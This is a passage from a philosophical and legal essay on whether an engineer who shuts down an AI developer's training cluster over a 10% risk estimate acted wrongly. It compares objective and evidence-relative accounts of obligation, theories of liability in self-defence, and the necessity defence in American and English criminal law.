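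We can test Graham's answer on the engineer's case if we measure how serious a wrong is by how much worse it is than the best available act. Delaying is 30 units worse than the best act if the run is dangerous and 2 units worse if it is harmless, or 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 units worse on average. Shutting down the cluster is 18 units worse on average, and doing nothing is 98 units worse. Each of these figures is 2 less than the expected loss in the table, because for every option we have subtracted the loss from the best act, which is 20 units in the dangerous case and 0 in the harmless one, or 2 on average. The two methods therefore rank the options in the same order whatever the probabilities are. An objectivist who reasons like this will always do what Zimmerman recommends, while believing that it is sometimes wrong. She could measure seriousness differently, for instance by treating any destruction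 of other people's property as especially grave, but a perspectivist could give property the same extra weight.

Uwe Steinhoff defends objective rules more bluntly in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*. Frowe had argued that such rules cannot guide people because they require different conduct in situations that people cannot tell apart. Steinhoff answers that a recipe calling for a pound of flour guides a cook even though someone might have filled the bag with something else. Rewriting the recipe to call for what the cook believes to be flour would not help. He is right about people who have a definite belief, even a false one. An engineer who was certain that the run was dangerous could follow the rule "stop dangerous runs". An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of danger can't, just as a cook couldn't follow the recipe with ten identical bags of which only one contained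 flour.

Perspectivists face a similar problem. Holly Smith imagines a doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. He can do nothing, which at worst might cost her the use of a foot, or try one of two treatments, which might cost her the use of a hand. He doesn't know any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him that one of the treatments has a higher expectable value than doing nothing, but not which one. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the worst outcomes. If so, Harry ought to choose an option that he knows is wrong on the Prospective View, just as Jill ought to choose one that she knows is wrong on the objective view. By Zimmerman's reasoning, we should then abandon his view for a rule of minimising the worst possible loss, and a case with even less information would presumably count against that rule too. Smith concludes that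 this argument cannot establish any view of obligation.

In 2008 Zimmerman answered questions like Harry's by saying that a person ought to do what is prospectively best whether or not he knows what that is. An objectivist could give Jill the same unhelpful answer. Zimmerman later revised his view significantly in response to Smith, according to a review of his *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

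Mason accepts Smith's point and defends the evidence-relative view on other grounds. Jackson had asked for "a story from the inside", a moral theory that a person can follow using what is present to her mind. Mason doubts that any plausible view will always provide one, because telling an unreasonable person to do what a reasonable person would do may not help him. She thinks Jill's case shows that risk itself affects what is right. Mason imagines driving up to a junction in the middle of the night. If she speeds through, she can send an email that may save many people a lot of money, but there is a small chance that she will hit a car she hasn't seen. On her view, that chance counts against speeding through even if the road is empty.

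This seems a better foundation for the evidence-relative view than the demand for guidance, but it needs a moral theory that can rank second-best options. Mason grants that there may be no second-best option when a person doesn't know how to fulfil an absolute duty, such as honouring one's parents. The engineer aims to prevent harm, and she can prevent more or less of it, so she does have second-best options.

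### If "ought" has several senses

Parfit thought both sides could be right. The engineer ought to have left the run alone given the facts, but she ought to have delayed it given her evidence, and both statements are useful. Ross had suggested in 1939 that people who disagree about whether an act was right often mean different things by "right".

Zimmerman finds this unsatisfying. He imagines that drug A would in fact be best for John, that Jill believes B would be, and that her evidence favours C. She asks an adviser what she ought to do, and he tells her that objectively she ought to prescribe A, subjectively B and prospectively C. Jill complains that he hasn't answered her, because she can prescribe only one drug and wants to know which "ought" to act on. Graham and Kiesewetter disagree about the answer to Jill's question, but they agree with Zimmerman that it is a single question. A person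 can believe that relative to her evidence she ought to delay and that relative to the facts she ought not to, but she can't rationally intend both.

Andrew Sepielli, in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, doubts that anyone ever has to choose between the senses of "ought" while deciding what to do. If the engineer were certain that one option was objectively best, she could take it. If she is uncertain, she asks which option is her best attempt at doing what she has objective reason to do. When she concludes that she should delay, she has already taken into account that delaying is certainly not the best option in fact. Sepielli compares this with dividing goods among several people. The fair division may be nobody's favourite, but once we have decided that it is fair, we don't have to decide again whether to choose it over the divisions that individuals prefer.

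Sepielli's account fits the engineer well when she is deciding what to do, but it leaves open how she and others should respond afterwards. Sepielli acknowledges that beliefs about wrongdoing also affect whether we apologise, offer compensation, or step in to stop somebody. When we make these judgements about other people or our own past conduct, we may know facts that the person acting did not. The engineer who learns that the run was harmless has to decide whether she owes the developer an apology, and telling her that she was wrong in one sense and right in another would not help her decide.

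People who separate the senses can reply that we should ask directly whether she ought to apologise, whether the technician was allowed to resist, and what the next engineer should do, without first deciding whether the shutdown was wrong in some privileged sense. This seems the most sensible approach, and it allows that the facts may matter more to some of these questions and the evidence more to others. But the developer and the engineer may still disagree about whether she should apologise, even if they agree on every sense in which she was right or wrong.

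Re'em Segev proposes a similar division for both law and morality in *Justification Under Uncertainty* (2012). He distinguishes the ideal aspect of a norm, which concerns what the norm ultimately requires, from its pragmatic aspect, which determines what to do under uncertainty. In an example that Barbara Levenbook describes in her review for Jotwell, a nurse should encourage a patient to drink from a cup if it contains medicine, but not if it contains poison. This is the ideal aspect, which depends on the facts. If the nurse doesn't know what is in the cup, what she should do depends on what she is justified in believing. Likewise, a law might permit someone to destroy property when this averts a greater harm. The facts determine whether the shutdown met that standard, but the engineer's justified beliefs determine whether she acted correctly under uncertainty.

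Segev thinks that acting correctly under uncertainty should count against holding a person criminally liable, and Levenbook finds this persuasive. She is less convinced by his claim that a legal defence should not mix the two aspects, for example by requiring both a reasonable belief and a real threat. There might be policy reasons for a mixed rule even if it gave people less warning of how a court would judge them.

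### Why sincerity is not enough

Few philosophers now would judge the engineer only by what she believed. Ross came to hold that a person ought to do what he thinks morally most suitable in the circumstances as he takes them to be. One of his arguments was that people are to blame exactly when they fail to do what they believe best, and also exactly when they fail in their obligations. Zimmerman answers that this leaves no room for excuses. If a person can do wrong without being to blame, the engineer's sincerity may show only that we should not blame her.

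The belief-relative view also has strange consequences. Kiesewetter points out that it would let a person discover her obligations just by introspection, and escape one by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth despite overwhelming evidence. A fanatic would act rightly if he was sincere enough. Mason adds that the view gives no help to someone who sincerely asks for it. If the engineer doesn't know what she ought to do, it is useless to tell her to do what she thinks is right. If she shut down the cluster because a baseless rumour had made her certain of disaster, her sincerity might reduce her blame, but it would be a poor reason to say she was permitted to do it.

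### The engineer and her adviser

In the original story, the engineer had no milder option. She had to choose between an expected loss of 100 units and a certain loss of 20. If the rights of the people harmed don't change the result, she ought to have shut down the cluster, whether we judge by her evidence or by her beliefs. An objectivist will probably call her a blameless wrongdoer.

If she could have delayed the run and had good reason to know it, the shutdown was wrong by her evidence too, because she accepted an expected loss almost three times as large as necessary. It would be much harder to call her blameless, and the shutdown could be right on the belief-relative view only if she mistakenly believed that nothing milder would work. But if the run had been dangerous, an objectivist would have to say that she ought to have shut it down, even though her evidence counted against it and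 she was merely lucky.

Suppose that before acting, the engineer asks someone who has seen the developer's test results and knows that the run is harmless. An objectivist adviser can tell her that she ought to leave the run alone, and mean it literally. For a perspectivist who considers only the engineer's present evidence, that advice is false, because she ought to delay the run until she learns more. Zimmerman accepts this and says that the adviser would be lying, although morally obliged to lie. Mason finds that clumsy and takes the adviser to mean that his own evidence supports leaving the run alone. She would expect the engineer to ask what that evidence is.

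Kiesewetter thinks perspectivists should pay more attention to time, and in *What Kind of Perspectivism?* (2018) he argues that Zimmerman looks at the wrong body of evidence. If the adviser can show the engineer the results before she has to act, it seems natural to count them among the evidence that determines what she ought to do when she acts. The adviser can then tell her the truth without being an objectivist. Both sides can agree that he should speak up. If he keeps quiet, the objectivist will say that the engineer still ought to have left the run alone, while the perspectivist will say that she ought to have delayed it and that the adviser was wrong to stay silent.

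If he can only give his word, what she should do depends largely on how much reason she has to trust him. Suppose he works for the developer. He would certainly call the run harmless if it were, but she thinks there is a 30% chance that he would say the same about a dangerous one. Her estimate of the danger should then fall from 10% to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.9), or about 3.2%. Delaying still has the lowest expected loss, about 3.5 units, compared with 20 for the shutdown and 32 for doing nothing. Leaving the run alone would be the best choice only if she thought there was less than a 2% chance that he would call a dangerous run harmless.

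## What the people wrongly harmed may claim, and whether they may resist

Even if the engineer ought to have shut down the cluster given her evidence, she may still have wronged the people she harmed. The developer and the customers normally have a right that she not damage their work, and the technician has a right that she not injure him. If any of them complains, she can reply either that the person was liable to the harm or that preventing a catastrophe was important enough to override the person's right. Someone whose right was only overridden may still have a claim to compensation, and perhaps permission to resist.

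### How a person becomes liable

Most writers on self-defence think that liable people have forfeited a right, as *Mortal Mistakes* (2022) observes, but disagree about how people forfeit it. In a standard test case devised by Jeff McMahan, a dangerous murderer has escaped from prison. His innocent twin hasn't heard about the escape. The twin's car breaks down near a house, and he rings the bell to ask to use the telephone. The homeowner, who has seen the news, mistakes the twin for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him.

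The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts of liability. On Thomson's causal account, a person is liable if she will violate somebody's right unless she is stopped, even if she cannot help it. On the responsibility account, which McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend, she must also be morally responsible for the threat. Otsuka takes this to mean that she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that they are dangerous. Jonathan Quong's moral status account adds that she must be treating her victim as though he lacked a right that he has. On the culpability account, she is liable only if she is to blame for the threat. The homeowner is liable on the first three accounts but not on the last, because her mistake is blameless. The twin is liable on none of them, because he threatens nobody.

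The developer seems to be in the twin's position, because its run was harmless. The engineer had good evidence of a danger, but it is hard to see how her evidence could take a right away from the developer. If the twin's right not to be shot depended on the homeowner's evidence, the twin could lose that right because of a broadcast he never heard.

### Whether evidence can remove a right

Bas van der Vossen (2016), in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*, accepts this consequence. He first argues, with an example modelled on Jackson's, that what a person ought to do depends on her evidence. The homeowner's evidence permits her to shoot, so other things being equal she does not wrong the twin, and therefore breaks no duty that she owes him. If he had a right that she not shoot him, she would owe him a duty not to, so he has no such right. Van der Vossen calls this result counterintuitive and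 worrying, and he used to think it clearly wrong, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Rivera-López and Venezia reply, in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, that a right can protect someone even if others may sometimes permissibly infringe it. This weakens the inference from "she was permitted to shoot" to "he had no right". In van der Vossen's own version of Jackson's example, a woman can be sure of stopping a bomber and avoiding a massacre only by killing five innocent people along with him. Her alternative is a gamble that might kill ninety-five. He thinks she ought to kill the five, yet describes them as not liable. People can therefore be permitted to harm someone who keeps his rights, if enough is at stake.

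In the twin's case only one life is at stake on each side, so it is hard to explain the homeowner's permission by saying that something more important overrode the twin's right. The engineer, however, was trying to prevent a catastrophe, so we can explain why she was permitted to act without supposing that the developer forfeited any right.

The engineer's 10% estimate also makes it harder to apply van der Vossen's view to the developer. On his principle, a person is liable if the defender justifiably believes that that person is about to violate someone's rights or has culpably tried to. The homeowner has good reason to believe this of the twin, but the engineer thought the run was probably harmless. So the developer would be liable to her only if exposing people to a 10% chance of catastrophe itself violated their rights.

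Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, also relies on evidence, but on the evidence of the person who might be liable. He holds that people are liable for an unjust threat only if they violated the norms that applied to them given their own evidence. A developer whose tests indicated that the run was safe would not be liable, however alarming the run looked from outside. But the engineer would not be liable either, because she followed her evidence. On Strawser's view, the people who resist her therefore cannot justify their force by saying that she was liable to it.

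### If the developer was culpable

Suppose instead that the developer's own tests had indicated a serious danger and that it went ahead without a good reason. The law professor Kimberly Ferzan's account of self-defence might then favour the engineer. As McMahan (2005) describes it in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, defensive force can be justified only against someone who is actually culpable. If the person is culpable, the defender's beliefs determine whether the force was necessary and proportionate, even if those beliefs are false. Ferzan therefore thinks a man is justified in killing a woman who is playing Russian roulette with his head, even if the chamber was empty. If he kills an actor because he mistakes a stage gun for a real one, he is only excused, because the actor did nothing culpable. This view is attractive because it makes culpable people bear the harm from the mistakes they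 provoke.

McMahan raises a difficulty for Ferzan by changing the roulette case so that a villain has persuaded the woman that she is taking part in a psychology experiment and that the bullet is a blank. Everything looks the same to the man she is aiming at, but she is no longer culpable, so Ferzan has to say that he is not justified in shooting her. It is also unclear what kind of culpability counts. A pedestrian may not shoot a driver to reduce a tiny risk of being run over just because the driver is lying to his wife on the phone. And if a man mistakes a woman's attempt at a spiteful pinch for a deadly attack and kills her, her small fault does not justify his response.

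These objections limit how much the developer's faults could help the engineer's case. If the developer had merely filed a safety report late, it would be culpable, but not for anything that could justify a $2 billion loss. Its culpability would have to concern the catastrophe she feared.

McMahan's own view is objectivist. He holds that the man in the roulette case acts reasonably but wrongly, and has a full excuse. On this view, the man can know in advance only that shooting is reasonable, because whether it is permissible depends on facts he cannot know. McMahan admits that this strikes most people as odd.

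### Permission without liability

Helen Frowe has proposed a compromise in which the defender's reasonable beliefs determine whether she may use force, and the facts determine whether the other person is liable to it. The homeowner may shoot even though the twin has forfeited no rights. This would suit both the engineer, who would have acted permissibly, and the developer, which would have kept its rights.

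Van der Vossen thinks the compromise is incoherent, because under it the twin has a right against the homeowner but the homeowner has no duty to respect that right. Frowe can reply that the homeowner does have a duty but something else overrides it, though in the twin's case it is again unclear what that would be.

Frowe treats self-defence as a special case because it is urgent and leaves no time to investigate. Steinhoff objects that mistaken self-defence kills innocent people, which is a reason to demand more care. Urgency is an even weaker reason for leniency towards someone who fears a training run that will last for weeks, although the engineer in the original story did have to act at once. Steinhoff also objects that, on Frowe's account, police officers who know that somebody is attacking a person who is not liable can't tell from this alone whether to step in, because she accepts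 that it is sometimes permissible to harm someone who is not liable.

### Stalker and Testimony

Rivera-López and Venezia concede that someone who knows his movements will look like an attack, and makes them anyway, may be more responsible for what follows than the defender he misleads. Bolinger's *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2020) builds a theory around such cases.

In the *Stalker* case, Dahlia is walking home alone at night when she notices Alex behind her. He stops when she stops, keeps following when she speeds up, and then rushes at her in an alley. She tases him, but he had only meant to frighten her. In *Testimony*, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is an assassin, and that she will survive only if she disables him before he attacks. She tases him when he comes up to shake hands, but the source was wrong. Both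 women had strong evidence, yet most people think that the dignitary wronged Alishan and that Dahlia did not wrong Alex.

Bolinger explains the difference by asking how a community should share the risk of mistakes. A defender may fail to stop a real attack, or she may harm someone who was no threat. If all defenders use their own judgement, those who care least about harming innocent people will be quickest to use force, and so will be less exposed to attack than more considerate people. Mistaken force will also fall mainly on groups that others find suspicious. Bolinger thinks this distribution of risk is unjust, and that people have a duty to cooperate in making it fairer.

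People can adopt a social rule about when a defender may assume that she faces an attacker. If Alex ignores the rule and behaves in a way everyone recognises as aggressive, he cannot demand that Dahlia take extra risks for his sake. If she mistakes him for an attacker and harms him in self-defence, she does not violate his rights, so her act is permissible and she needs no excuse.

A rule that simply allowed people to act on good evidence would not be fair, because Alishan could neither foresee nor prevent the false report about him. Nor would it protect people from the biases that affect what frightened defenders notice. Bolinger therefore limits the rule to certain behaviour, which she calls assumptive signals, and sets these conditions:

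- It is public knowledge in the community that the behaviour exposes a person to defensive force.
- Everyone can typically avoid the behaviour without undue cost.
- The defender has made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and has none that undermines the signal.
- The harm would have been permissible if the threat had been real.

The person giving the signal need not intend it. A man who hurries after a lone woman in a parking garage because his car is next to hers has no complaint if she uses a taser on him, since he could easily have waited or taken another route. Suppose instead that a black man runs out of the rain towards a cash machine and reaches for his wallet, and a woman who knows the local crime statistics thinks he is reaching for a gun. He does have a complaint if she uses a taser on him, because he cannot avoid being black and it would be unfair to make him stay away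 from cash machines.

### Whether a public warning is a threatening signal

Leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that AI could end humanity. Suppose the developer's chief executive has said so too. The engineer might argue that this makes the developer more like Alex than Alishan. The executive made the statement publicly, deliberately and voluntarily, and the engineer relied on the developer's own words rather than on a rumour.

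But a signal must carry information about whether there is a threat. If developers issue the same warnings whether their training runs are dangerous or harmless, a warning gives the engineer no reason to change her estimate of the danger from this run. Careful developers may even issue more warnings than careless ones. Bolinger observes that a signal weakens each time it occurs without the thing it is supposed to indicate, and many training runs have ended safely after such warnings. It is also not public knowledge that a company exposes its equipment to destruction by talking about the dangers of AI.

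The condition about the burden of avoiding a signal is harder to apply than it first appears. A developer could easily stay silent about the dangers, but other people need to hear about them to protect themselves. Bolinger holds that a signal is unsuitable if the burden of avoiding it would undermine the security that the rule is supposed to provide. A rule that allowed people to attack companies for being candid would undermine that security by encouraging companies to stay silent.

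The developer's best reply is that a warning is nearly the opposite of a threat. Alex behaved like an attacker, whereas a chemical company that publishes the hazards of its plant is behaving responsibly. The executive said that AI could end humanity, not that this run would, and may have said it to persuade governments to regulate the industry.

This seems right about general warnings, but it is less convincing for more specific statements. Suppose the executive had announced that this run had a 10% chance of killing everyone and that the company would go ahead anyway to keep up with a competitor. The threatening behaviour would be the decision to proceed, and the announcement would be evidence of it. The company could have avoided the danger by not starting the run, and it would be awkward for the company to complain that the engineer had believed its estimate. Even so, there is no established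 convention by which developers would know that such a decision exposes them to force from private individuals, and most people would probably expect the authorities to deal with it. Until there was such a convention, the case would fail Bolinger's first condition.

Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, separates a right from the benefits that usually come with it, such as standing to complain or to claim compensation. He developed the distinction for people who only appear to be attacking, such as someone bluffing with an unloaded gun. A developer that announces a 10% chance of catastrophe and goes ahead is not bluffing, but one could similarly say that it keeps its right to the cluster while losing some of its standing to complain.

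In the original story the developer made no such announcement. If the engineer's 10% came from a researcher she trusted, her case closely resembles *Testimony*. Her mistake may have been entirely rational, but on Bolinger's account she still wronged the developer. Bolinger's earlier article, *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017), concludes that if racial bias made every evidence-based rule for self-defence unjust, the only fair rule would be a strict one that permits no mistakes. A strict rule might also be fairest for AI while people cannot agree on what a dangerous training run looks like, since developers would not know what to avoid.

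### The customers and the technician

The customers and the technician did nothing to signal a threat. Renting space in the same data centre as an AI developer is not a sign of aggression. Neither the customers nor the technician are liable even on van der Vossen's view, because the engineer knew they were bystanders and had no evidence that any of them was about to violate anyone's rights.

Her only defence against them is necessity, and they keep their rights whether or not that defence succeeds. Their claims are therefore more secure than a culpable developer's would be. The technician's claim is the strongest, because a right against bodily injury is harder to override than a right against financial loss.

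They can also expect an apology. Bolinger thinks that even Dahlia should regret what she did to Alex, and perhaps apologise or explain herself, because people should feel sorry for doing unnecessary harm. If so, the engineer can apologise to the developer without conceding that she violated its rights.

### Who may stop her

Suppose a guard finds the engineer about to shut down the cluster. The criminal-law theorist George Fletcher defends the rule that nobody may forcibly resist justified force, arguing that two people fighting each other cannot both be justified. Under this rule, if the engineer's evidence justified the shutdown, the guard and the technician would have to stand aside. Fletcher avoids this result by denying that a reasonable mistake can justify force.

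Van der Vossen avoids it by rejecting the idea that only one side can be justified. The homeowner has good evidence that the twin is a murderer, while the twin knows he is harmless and can see she is about to shoot him. Van der Vossen holds that each is liable to the other's force, and calls this a tragedy. A third person who knows the twin is innocent may intervene on his behalf.

The guard and the engineer could be in a similar position. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $115 billion and the shutdown $2.3 billion. The engineer's evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, so for her the expected loss from letting the run continue is $11.5 billion, and she has reason to stop it. The guard has seen an audit that she hasn't, and his evidence supports a chance of only 1%. For him the expected loss is $1.15 billion, half the cost of the shutdown, so he has reason to stop her. If only money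 counted, each would be acting correctly on the evidence they had. The guard should tell her about the audit first if there is time, because she might change her mind. If he had only her evidence, he would have no such reason to interfere, though he might still have his duties as a guard.

Steinhoff would object that the law should determine which of the two the police help. Under an objective rule, an officer who knows the run is harmless should protect the cluster. But the rule is much less useful to an officer who knows no more than the engineer.

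If the guard may intervene, he still has to limit his force. The engineer would have a complaint if he injured her when he could have led her away. The developer's conduct may matter too. McMahan argues that a bystander who knows the man in the roulette case is safe should not kill him to protect the woman with the gun, because she culpably created the crisis. By the same reasoning, the guard should be slower to use serious force to protect a developer that had culpably ignored signs of danger. He could still protect the technician, who had no part in it.

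The technician has more reason than the guard to resist, because he is the one who will be hurt. On the responsibility account, the engineer is liable to his force because she knowingly risked harming innocent people, and it is fairer for her to suffer the harm from her gamble than for him to. Critics answer that it is unfair to call her a gambler if her evidence was that she was morally required to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark has pointed out a different problem with Quong's account. The engineer thought that a greater good overrode the technician's rights, not that he had none, so on this account she is not liable. Quong thinks people may give their own safety extra weight, so he could still let the technician defend himself, but the guard could not rely on that permission to help a stranger.

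If the run really had been dangerous, the technician's position would be harder to defend. In a case philosophers discuss, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards a workman. Steinhoff thinks the workman may kill the bystander to save himself. McMahan thinks he may prevent the diversion only if he can do so harmlessly, for instance by jamming the switch. Frowe thinks he may not prevent it at all, because morality requires the bystander to save the five.

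The engineer's shutdown would have saved nobody, so on the facts Frowe's reason doesn't apply to the technician. The technician may not know those facts, but if he also has no evidence of any danger, he sees only someone about to injure him. He would then have a duty to submit only if evidence he has never seen could impose one. Fletcher's principle, combined with the view that evidence justifies action, implies that it can, which seems a good reason to reject at least one of them.

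## How criminal law treats mistaken belief in an emergency

Suppose a prosecutor charges the engineer with destroying the cluster and injuring the technician. She admits both and pleads necessity, and the prosecutor replies that there was no emergency. That reply would end her defence under some rules but would hardly matter under others, where the court would look at what she believed.

### Deeds and reasons

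On Paul Robinson's deeds theory, the reply rules out justification because the shutdown avoided no harm, though the engineer might still have an excuse. Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, argues that using "justified" this way leads to fairer verdicts and makes it easier to tell the public which conduct the law permits. If a court called the engineer justified, people could not tell whether it approved of shutting down harmless runs or merely forgave those who do it by mistake.

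In *Testing Competing Theories*, Robinson later compared both theories with the views of ordinary people and found that the deeds theory fitted them better. This is relevant if verdicts are meant to inform the public.

George Fletcher holds that an act is justified only if there is a real need for it and the actor believes there is. *Mistake of Fact in the Objective Theory of Justification* (Christopher 1994) discusses Fletcher's example of two men, Dan and Allan. Dan reasonably but wrongly thinks that Allan is attacking him, so he attacks Allan, who fights back. Fletcher and Robinson hold that only Allan is justified and that Dan has an excuse. On the usual Anglo-American view both are justified, which Fletcher thinks is impossible.

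Kent Greenawalt defends the Anglo-American view. He doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between justification and excuse, and he describes people who act admirably on mistaken information. He argues that their conduct must be justified because it is not morally wrong. Michael Moore objects that Greenawalt's use of these examples assumes what he needs to prove, because someone who judges acts by the facts will say that the conduct was wrong, however admirable the person. Moore is right, but the examples do show that calling such conduct wrong is hard to accept.

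Christopher instead changes Fletcher's example and argues that both Fletcher's theory and Robinson's then contradict themselves. If Dan and Allan each mistakenly believe at the same moment that the other is about to attack, and both use force, neither man's force is justified, because neither was going to attack. But each is then resisting unjustified force, which seems to justify his own. This puzzle arises because self-defence depends on whether the other person's force is lawful. Necessity doesn't depend on that, so the puzzle gives the engineer no reason to reject the deeds theory.

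The dispute over reasonable mistakes is largely about whether to call the conduct justified or excused. Dressler observes that hardly anyone thinks a court should convict a person who acted on reasonable appearances. The theories disagree more about verdicts when the danger is real but the person has no good reason to believe in it.

### The constable and the wood thief

The standard example is the English case of *R v Dadson*. In 1850 George Dadson, a constable, was guarding a copse in Kent where people had been stealing wood. A man came out carrying wood and ran when Dadson called to him, so Dadson shot him in the leg. At the time, an officer could lawfully shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had earlier convictions for it. This thief had them, but Dadson did not know this. The judges upheld Dadson's conviction for the shooting because the felony "was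 not known to the prisoner at the time" (case report, quoted in Westen 2018, *Unwitting Justification*).

Westen doubts that anyone can document another real case of this kind, although theorists have argued about it since an exchange between Robinson and Fletcher in 1975. He thinks they disagree about less than it seems. In an example he takes from Steinhoff, Jill shoots Earl dead because she dislikes his nose, not knowing that he was about to murder someone. On either theory, Jill is guilty of at least attempted murder, because she believed the killing was unjustified. The theorists disagree only about whether she is also guilty of murder. Westen sides with Robinson, who would convict her only of the attempt.

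This compromise does not work for an engineer who acts on a baseless rumour and happens to stop a run that really was dangerous. Unlike Jill, she thought she was saving people, so she did not attempt a crime. On Robinson's theory she is justified. The rule in *Dadson* does not count against her either, because she believed in the danger. A court could convict her only if the law also required her belief to be reasonable, and it would then be punishing her for an act that saved everyone.

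### Whether a 10% chance is enough

The engineer's plea is more difficult than most pleas of mistaken self-defence because she thought the run was probably safe, whereas Dan was sure that Allan was attacking him.

Ghanayim (2007), a comparative survey, defines a mistaken justification as one where the person would have had a defence if the belief had been true. The engineer believed that the run had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and that nothing milder would remove the risk. If a court would reject her defence even if both beliefs were true, her mistake about the run would not matter. She would have made a mistake about what the law allows, like the father in Ghanayim's example who thinks he may beat his child severely to discipline him. Courts are usually much less forgiving of such mistakes than of mistakes about the facts.

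Ghanayim adds that someone who merely suspects that the justifying facts exist has not made this kind of mistake. Whether this excludes the engineer depends on whether the justifying fact is a coming catastrophe, which she only suspected, or a serious risk of one, which she was convinced existed.

The second reading is more plausible. Some critics worry that a rescue ship may always arrive just after the crew has thrown passengers overboard to save the rest. In its *Commentary on §703-302*, the Hawaii State Legislature replies that all defences based on a threat rely on probability, since nobody can guarantee that a raised knife will come down. But the commentary also quotes an English textbook that refers to a "high degree of probability" of disaster, and 10% is not high. The engineer would have to persuade the court that a lower probability is enough when the possible harm is enormous.

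### The Model Penal Code

Section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) justifies conduct that the actor "believes to be necessary to avoid a harm or evil". The section requires neither a real emergency nor an imminent harm. So it is enough that the engineer believed there was a danger and that only the shutdown would avert it.

The harm she was trying to avoid must be greater than the harm that the law against destroying property is meant to prevent, and her own opinion about which is worse does not count. According to the section on the Code in Dressler's textbook, the judge or jury makes this comparison, and the drafters left open which of them should do it. The court would compare the damage with the catastrophe she feared, because the provision refers to the harm "sought to be avoided". The provision does not specify how to treat a harm that was only possible.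 Suppose the catastrophe would have cost $15 billion and had a 10% chance of happening. The full cost far exceeds the $2.3 billion loss, but the cost discounted for probability is only $1.5 billion, so the verdict could depend on whether the court applies that discount.

She can still be liable if her mistake was careless. If she was reckless in judging that the shutdown was necessary, she loses the defence to any crime that a person can commit recklessly, but if she was only negligent, she loses it just for crimes of negligence. The *Model Penal Code* defines a reckless person as one who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a negligent person as one who should have been aware of such a risk. Both require a gross departure from proper conduct, so a small slip in reading a test report would be neither.

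The engineer consciously accepted a 90% chance that the shutdown was unnecessary. This was not reckless if the possible catastrophe was bad enough to justify taking that chance. An engineer who acted on a rumour she suspected was worthless would probably be reckless. If the rumour had made her certain of disaster, she would be negligent at most, because she was not aware of any risk that she was wrong. Under the Code, destroying property and injuring someone are normally crimes only if the person was at least reckless, so her certainty may spare her a conviction she would have faced if she had doubted the rumour.

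If the engineer could instead plead that she was using force to defend others against the developer, section 3.09 would apply the same rule to a careless belief. Even if that force was justified, she could still be convicted under that section if she recklessly or negligently injured the technician, who was a bystander. Section 3.10 might also give her a defence to the property charge, because it adopts any privilege she would have if the developer sued her.

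Few American courts apply section 3.02 as the drafters wrote it. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that Congress and most state legislatures have never enacted a general necessity defence, and that the states that have restrict it heavily. Hawaii's version, *§703-302 Choice of evils*, still refers to the actor's belief but requires the harm to be imminent. The legislature has also added a general requirement of reasonableness, so a negligent mistake can remove the defence even to an intentional crime.

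### California

California judges use a standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The engineer would have to prove six things:

- She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
- She had no adequate legal alternative.
- Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one avoided.
- She actually believed that the shutdown was necessary to prevent the threatened harm.
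- A reasonable person would also have believed this.
- She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Only the fourth and fifth conditions mention belief. Read literally, the other four depend on the facts, and the engineer fails the first because there was no emergency. On that reading, the defence requires both a reasonable belief and a real danger.

Her lawyer would argue that this makes the fifth condition almost pointless. If the emergency must be real and there must be no legal alternative, jurors have little reason to ask how things would have looked to a reasonable person. On this argument, it makes more sense to accept a reasonable belief in place of the facts. The wording of the instruction does not settle the matter. In *People v. Weber*, a California appeal court said that the situation "presented to the defendant" had to be an emergency, which leaves some room for her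 lawyer's argument.

She also bears the burden of proving that each of the six conditions was more likely than not met. If "emergency" meant a catastrophe that was really coming, even an engineer who had prevented one would usually lose, because evidence of a 10% chance cannot show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. The first condition makes sense in cases like hers only if a serious risk can be an emergency. If jurors then judged the risk by the evidence available when she acted, she could satisfy that condition even though the run was harmless.

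The engineer would need to explain why she did not go to the authorities in order to show that she had no legal alternative. In *P. v. Pettway CA3*, another California appeal, the defendant relied on earlier decisions that allow a necessity defence when there is no time to report to the authorities or when reporting would be futile. The engineer had no time, but someone who had worried about the run for weeks could not claim that.

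Federal courts in California and other western states are clearer about mistakes. *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, the Ninth Circuit's commentary on jury instructions, cites a 2025 decision, *United States v. Powers*, which clarified that reasonableness applies to the second, third and fourth elements of the defence: whether harm was imminent, whether the act would prevent it, and whether there was a legal alternative. The court does not leave the first element, that the defendant chose the lesser evil, to her judgement. A reasonable mistake about the run would therefore be compatible with the federal defence.

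### England

English courts once required a belief in the need for self-defence to be honest and reasonable, as the Court of Criminal Appeal held in *R v Chisam* (1963). The Court of Appeal abandoned the reasonableness requirement in *R v Williams* in 1983. Williams saw a man dragging a youth along the street and punched him to make him stop. The man had in fact seen the youth rob a woman and was trying to detain him. The court quashed the conviction because Williams was entitled to be judged on the facts as he believed them to be. Assault requires an intention to use unlawful force, and someone who believes he is defending a victim lacks that intention.

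The Privy Council approved this rule in *Beckford v The Queen* in 1987, and Parliament put it into section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008. Jurors may treat an unreasonable belief as a sign that the defendant is lying about having held it. But if he did hold it, he can rely on it even if it was unreasonable, unless it was due to voluntary intoxication. The jury still decides whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances as he believed them to be.

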